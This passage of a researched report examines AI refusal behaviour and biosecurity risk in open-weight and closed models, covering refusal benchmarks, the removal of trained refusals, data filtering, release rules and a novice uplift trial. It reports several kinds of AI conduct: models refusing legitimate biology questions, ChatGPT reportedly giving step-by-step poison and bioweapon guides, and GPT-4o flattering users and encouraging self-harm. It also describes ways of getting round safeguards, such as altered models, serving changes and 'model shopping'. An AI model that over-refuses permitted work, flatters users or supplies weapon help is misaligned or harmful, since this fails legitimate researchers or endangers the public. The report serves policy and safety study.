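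Collecting more anecdotes wouldn't produce a reliable refusal rate, because people are much more likely to write about a refusal than about an ordinary answer. Even a fairly permissive service will generate complaints. If a model refuses 2% of legitimate questions at random, someone who asks 50 of them has about a 64% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). LatchBio quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped create BioSecBench-Refusal, describing his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration". That suggests refusals were frequent in his work, but his work is also the kind most likely to set off a filter.

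A laboratory could do better fairly cheaply by logging every question its staff ask for a month, including those that get answers, and sending the whole log to an open-weight and a closed model. Constantinides and Quick also found that, within a single week, Claude refused a question about DNA structure but discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Because its strictness varied, the closed model would need several runs on different days.

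The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, another summary of the *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, partly to avoid blocking health researchers.

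These reports don't give a refusal rate either, because they leave out the number of refused requests. But they are direct evidence that a closed service with refusal training and filters sometimes answered real people who asked for dangerous content. OpenAI could at least find these conversations afterwards and suspend the accounts, which no developer can do for private copies of an open-weight model.

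## What releasing the weights changes, and how developers decide on release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still control its own service, but not the copies other people download. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, so anyone with a copy can alter it. The developer therefore has to judge before release whether the model would be acceptable without its refusals, and companies use quite different rules to decide this.

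### What the developer gives up

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't filter or monitor their use of that copy, and can't repair or withdraw it. This is a serious loss because safeguards are often wrong at first. If OpenAI had already published the weights of the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that almost never refused SecureBio's DNA-screening task, it could have offered the corrected version a week later, but anyone with the original could have kept using it.

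Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working.

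A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited this. A licence may deter a company with a legal department but is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Several people, often in different countries, may modify and republish an open-weight model before it reaches its final user. If the last version no longer refuses, the fault could lie with the original developer, someone who retrained the model for a harmless purpose, or the host.

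Other people benefit from some of the developer's loss of control. A laboratory that runs its own copy doesn't suddenly find its work blocked by a new filter, as users of closed services sometimes do. Researchers can also study the model's safeguards without asking permission.

### Whether trained refusals last

In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two open-weight models whose trained refusals had been removed by third parties complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, and the pilot covered terrorism in general, but there is no obvious reason why refusals about biology would be harder to remove.

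Someone can misuse an altered model without having altered it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions made specifically to disable safeguards. A high refusal rate, such as Muse Glimmer's on BioTIER, therefore measures only how the model behaves as its developer released it. Many people still use that version, including most customers of hosting companies and anyone who asks on impulse, but the rate is very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get.

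Refusals can also disappear without hostile intent. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) gave 75 biology prompts to five open-weight models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. One model refused 65 of the prompts when served one way and none when served another. The higher count doesn't indicate a good safeguard either, because 23 of the prompts were harmless and the model must have refused at least 13 of those.

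Two of the other models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts, and one never clearly refused anything. The best of the five refused 91% of the prompts in the most hazardous group and 30% of the harmless ones.

DeLeeuw did this work alone over a weekend, and a software fault at first mislabelled 29 of one model's replies, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Larger models may also be more robust. But a drop from 65 refusals to zero is too large to be noise, so a careless host could lose a model's refusals without noticing. Differences in how the model was served could also explain some of the conflicts between benchmarks that tested the same open-weight model.

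### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, other developers had mostly estimated the risk of an open-weight release from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI objected that this measures only the released version, which a capable attacker would alter. Before the release, it therefore made its own altered version of gpt-oss-120b, which didn't refuse and was as good at biology as the company could make it.

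OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. The imagined attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

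For the first question, OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that it had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High.

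That conclusion depends partly on whether OpenAI had rated o3 correctly. A 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, put the chance that o3 could substantially help amateurs at perhaps 35%, if someone drew out its full abilities. The post points out that o3 had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and that no public test ruled out the possibility. If o3 was in fact above the risk threshold, a slightly weaker model could be too.

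For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The altered version was generally the strongest, but not by much; on SecureBio's tests it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI hadn't retrained the rival models in the same way, so an attacker could have got more from them than the comparison shows, and the real lead was probably smaller.

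OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model in August 2025. The decision was reasonable on the second question but more debatable on the first.

A refusal rate can't settle a release decision. On a test that includes planning biological attacks, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, but the altered version scored above the human experts. Testing only the released model would not have shown a developer how much the model knew.

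The specific comparisons are now out of date, since o3 and the three rival models are well over a year old. The study's approach remains more relevant, but like any test of this kind, it reflects only the attacker's skill at the time of the test, and the weights will still be available when people have better training methods. OpenAI can rerun the study on gpt-oss with newer methods, but it can't recall the weights if the result is bad.

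### Filtering the training data

If refusals can be removed, an alternative is to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology.

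The filter had up to two steps. A list of keywords flagged documents that mentioned sensitive topics, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the sensitive topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to train the missing knowledge into them, the models resisted through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added to other models after training.

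O'Brien and colleagues tested an obvious gap in filtering and found that when the prompt contained the relevant text, filtered models could use it about as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But no defence they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

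They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much computing for anyone who can retrain a model at all. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The public dataset and test questions behind their experiments cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data a real attacker would need.

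Later studies mostly support filtering, with one apparent exception:

| Study | Largest model | What the developer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Removed documents on dual-use biology | Knowledge stayed low through 10,000 steps of hostile retraining |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Removed individual medical tokens | Medical ability matched an unfiltered model with about 1/7,000 of the training compute |
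| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtered medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during training | Recovery took over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | about 120 billion | Filtered hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets | No visible loss of biological ability from the halving |

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They found that removing single words and phrases from the training data harmed the models' other abilities less than removing whole documents. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

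Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Filtering could have weakened refusal training, because a model might need to know something about a dangerous subject to recognize and decline questions about it. Given this result, a developer may not have to choose between filtering and refusal training, at least for a subject as easy to recognize as medicine.

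In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training the model against medical knowledge during its initial training. Their result suggests that developers can do more than filter at this stage, but the model had only one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective. Their claim is based on a comparison by OpenAI, which found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, although gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biological text. This shows that a model can learn the subject from half the material, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer removes nearly all the text on a dangerous topic.

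The choice of what to remove from the training data may matter more. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but works poorly for niche topics. The topics in BioTIER's catastrophic group are very narrow, so a developer may have to remove much of the useful biology around them too. That would make the model less attractive to the scientists who most want open weights.

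Evidence from biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, is less favourable. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover abilities that filtering was meant to remove. Retraining improved some dual-use abilities of Evo 2, a DNA model, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cautions that nobody can tell how much protection the filtering had given without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Sequence models don't hold conversations or refuse requests, so these findings are only a rough guide to chatbots.

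Filtering is probably the most durable protection an open-weight developer has, but no one has yet shown that it works in a frontier model. The main uncertainty is whether it works at larger scale. The largest model in *Deep Ignorance* is about one-seventieth the size of Beam, and larger models might piece a subject together from the fragments a filter misses. *Deep Ignorance* also measured knowledge that is related to dangerous topics but not itself dangerous.

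### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and OpenAI's High level concern help for people without expert skills. According to Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High.

When a closed model reaches such a threshold, its developer still releases it, but with filters and monitoring. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can run it without those safeguards. The reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss study would make it hard for the company to justify publishing the weights of GPT-5.5, even though it sells access to the model.

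Reflection AI uses a marginal-risk test, which measures how much danger a release adds beyond what is already available. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models.

The two rules can lead to very different conclusions from the same evidence. Beam scored about twice as high as the median expert on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. That would be a reason for concern and further testing under a capability threshold, but it is reassuring under a marginal-risk test because four other open-weight models scored within a point of Beam.

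Marginal risk is sensible to measure. If Reflection AI had withheld Beam, an attacker could have used one of those other models, so withholding it would have achieved little. But the baseline rises with every release. If developers treat an increase of 3 points on some test of dangerous ability as immaterial, ten releases, each 3 points above the last, would all pass and together raise the available level by 30 points.

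A capability threshold doesn't drift this way, but it binds only the company that adopts it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. OpenAI asked both kinds of question about gpt-oss, which is better than relying on either alone. Using both prevents the drift only if the company keeps to its threshold after competitors have passed it.

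### Beam's trial with 20 novices

Reflection AI supported its rating with a human trial, which is more than most open-weight developers have done. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them a pre-launch version of Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, with the models' names hidden. Each person had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, using only the assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work.

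An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of its total score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary sequence of stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Almost all of the difference comes from one person, who scored 56 with Kimi K3. Without that person, the Kimi group's mean would be about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant and concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

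The trial can't support that conclusion because the Beam group had only ten people. If a fraction p of all novices could write a good plan with Beam, the chance that none of ten would do so is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. No successes among ten people is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about one in four.

The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure how much either model helps. It compared only Beam and Kimi K3 with each other. That provides some evidence about whether Beam is riskier than Kimi K3, which is what a marginal-risk test needs, but not about whether either is safe.

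The score of 56 deserves attention apart from the average because the concern is the rare person who does well, rather than the typical person. One participant in ten, with no scientific background, scored more than halfway up the scale in five hours using a model that anyone can download. That person may have been unusually able or lucky, and the plan might have failed in a laboratory. A larger trial should measure how often this happens.

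Beam's users may also have done worse in the trial because Beam refuses dangerous biological prompts far more often than Kimi K3. Reflection AI doesn't report removing the refusals for the trial. If they were still in place, the trial tested Beam as released, not a version that an attacker had altered to stop refusing. OpenAI had tried to avoid this weakness with gpt-oss.

The company describes the trial as one of several pieces of evidence and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Its rating also relies on test scores and on the difficulty of carrying out an attack in practice, which support the rating better than the trial does.

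### Chinese developers and the law

There is less public evidence about release rules at the Chinese companies whose models dominate open-weight use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.AI co-wrote a general framework with Concordia AI, but that does not replace an assessment of GLM-5.2 itself.

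The same article cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The model refused about a third of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. These findings can both be right because a model that declines an explicit request may still carry out a technical task, as Beam did.

The refusal tests show how some models from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba behave, but not whether any of these companies would keep a model's weights private above some level of biological capability. Low refusal rates could mean that a company has no rule for withholding weights, or that it judges current models not dangerous enough to need one.

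Chinese law gives these companies little specific direction. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited in The Next Web, also finds that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

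The European Union goes further. Marshall and colleagues note that the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice, published a month earlier, helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code recommends safety measures before release for both open-weight and closed models. Developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, so for these the Code puts more emphasis on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on them.

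Documentation and warnings are sensible, but they don't stop a hostile user from altering the weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models for cyber risk covers some closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones, according to The Next Web.

Western open-weight developers haven't always been more forthcoming. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticized Meta for releasing its newest open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral AI for publishing only a framework for moderating inputs. Meta's later report on Muse Glimmer improves on this.

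### Do strict closed models protect anyone?

Each of these rules applies to one company, but an attacker can choose any model. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping". They found that the most permissive model in BioTIER, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts (95.2%). Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388.

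Combining models adds little, because one permissive model answers nearly every prompt. On this view, Claude's refusal of 95% of the prompts provides very little protection. Anyone whose request is refused can download DeepSeek-V3.1, and DeepSeek can't recall the weights. If every developer agreed on what to refuse, switching models would no longer get around refusals in future models, but a single exception would make it work again.

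The argument is strong on which model will answer but weaker on who gets useful help, since BioTIER doesn't check whether the answers are right. Marshall and colleagues say a strict model matters much less if a *comparably capable* permissive one is available, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was already old when they tested it.

How much protection this leaves depends on the capability gap between open-weight and closed models. The gap seems small for factual and troubleshooting questions. The best open-weight models slightly outscored Meta's closed Muse Spark on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, though the scores may have been from different versions of the test.

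The gap looks larger for long technical tasks. On SecureBio's Screening Evasion tasks, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, averaged 46.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8% without its safeguards on the advanced version of the test. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that a strict closed model's safeguards still block some ability that an attacker can't get by downloading an open-weight model.

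Good safeguards on a closed model can also delay an attacker's access until open-weight models reach the same ability, which Epoch AI estimated takes about four months. The 2025 forum post gives a guess that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. At that rate, a four-month delay would prevent roughly 33,000 expected deaths.

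The figure is very uncertain. The post puts the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million people, at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and 100,000 would require about 0.33%. The calculation also assumes that closed models' safeguards work well and that someone would use the new ability immediately. Still, even a tenth of the estimate would justify a fair amount of inconvenience. The delay is more valuable if governments and companies use it to improve their defences.

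Not every dangerous user looks for the model most likely to comply. Hundreds of people reportedly asked ChatGPT about biological weapons or poisons, although more permissive models were available. Some of them probably didn't know of an alternative or didn't want the trouble of finding one.

The randomized trial of novices with mid-2025 models found no significant overall benefit in laboratory work. Such limited evidence of real-world help is sometimes used to argue that permissive models aren't doing much harm yet. But if current models give amateurs little practical help, refusals by a closed model such as Claude prevent little harm, just as compliance by DeepSeek causes little. The finding therefore doesn't favour either strict or permissive models, and it may not hold for newer ones.

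The forum post also argues for tolerating some open-weight releases despite the expected deaths. The main concern is a later and larger danger, that people lose control of much more powerful AI. Open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent this and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The post concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the biological risk at the first threshold, but that releases would become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or the design of new biological weapons.

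The benefit of releasing the most dangerous weights depends on how useful the largest open-weight models are to safety researchers. One reply to the post argues that researchers mostly use much smaller models, which developers could release without publishing their most capable ones. If that is right, this benefit is small. The post's author accepts that the benefit is uncertain and does not oppose either position very firmly.

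People on both sides could agree on measures that work whichever model an attacker uses. The post recommends that companies releasing open-weight models at least filter virology out of the training data. The post's guess is that this would cut the risk by a factor of two or three. An attacker with an altered model would still need to buy DNA. According to the post, better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, would probably help more than filtering and could remove most of the risk from amateurs.
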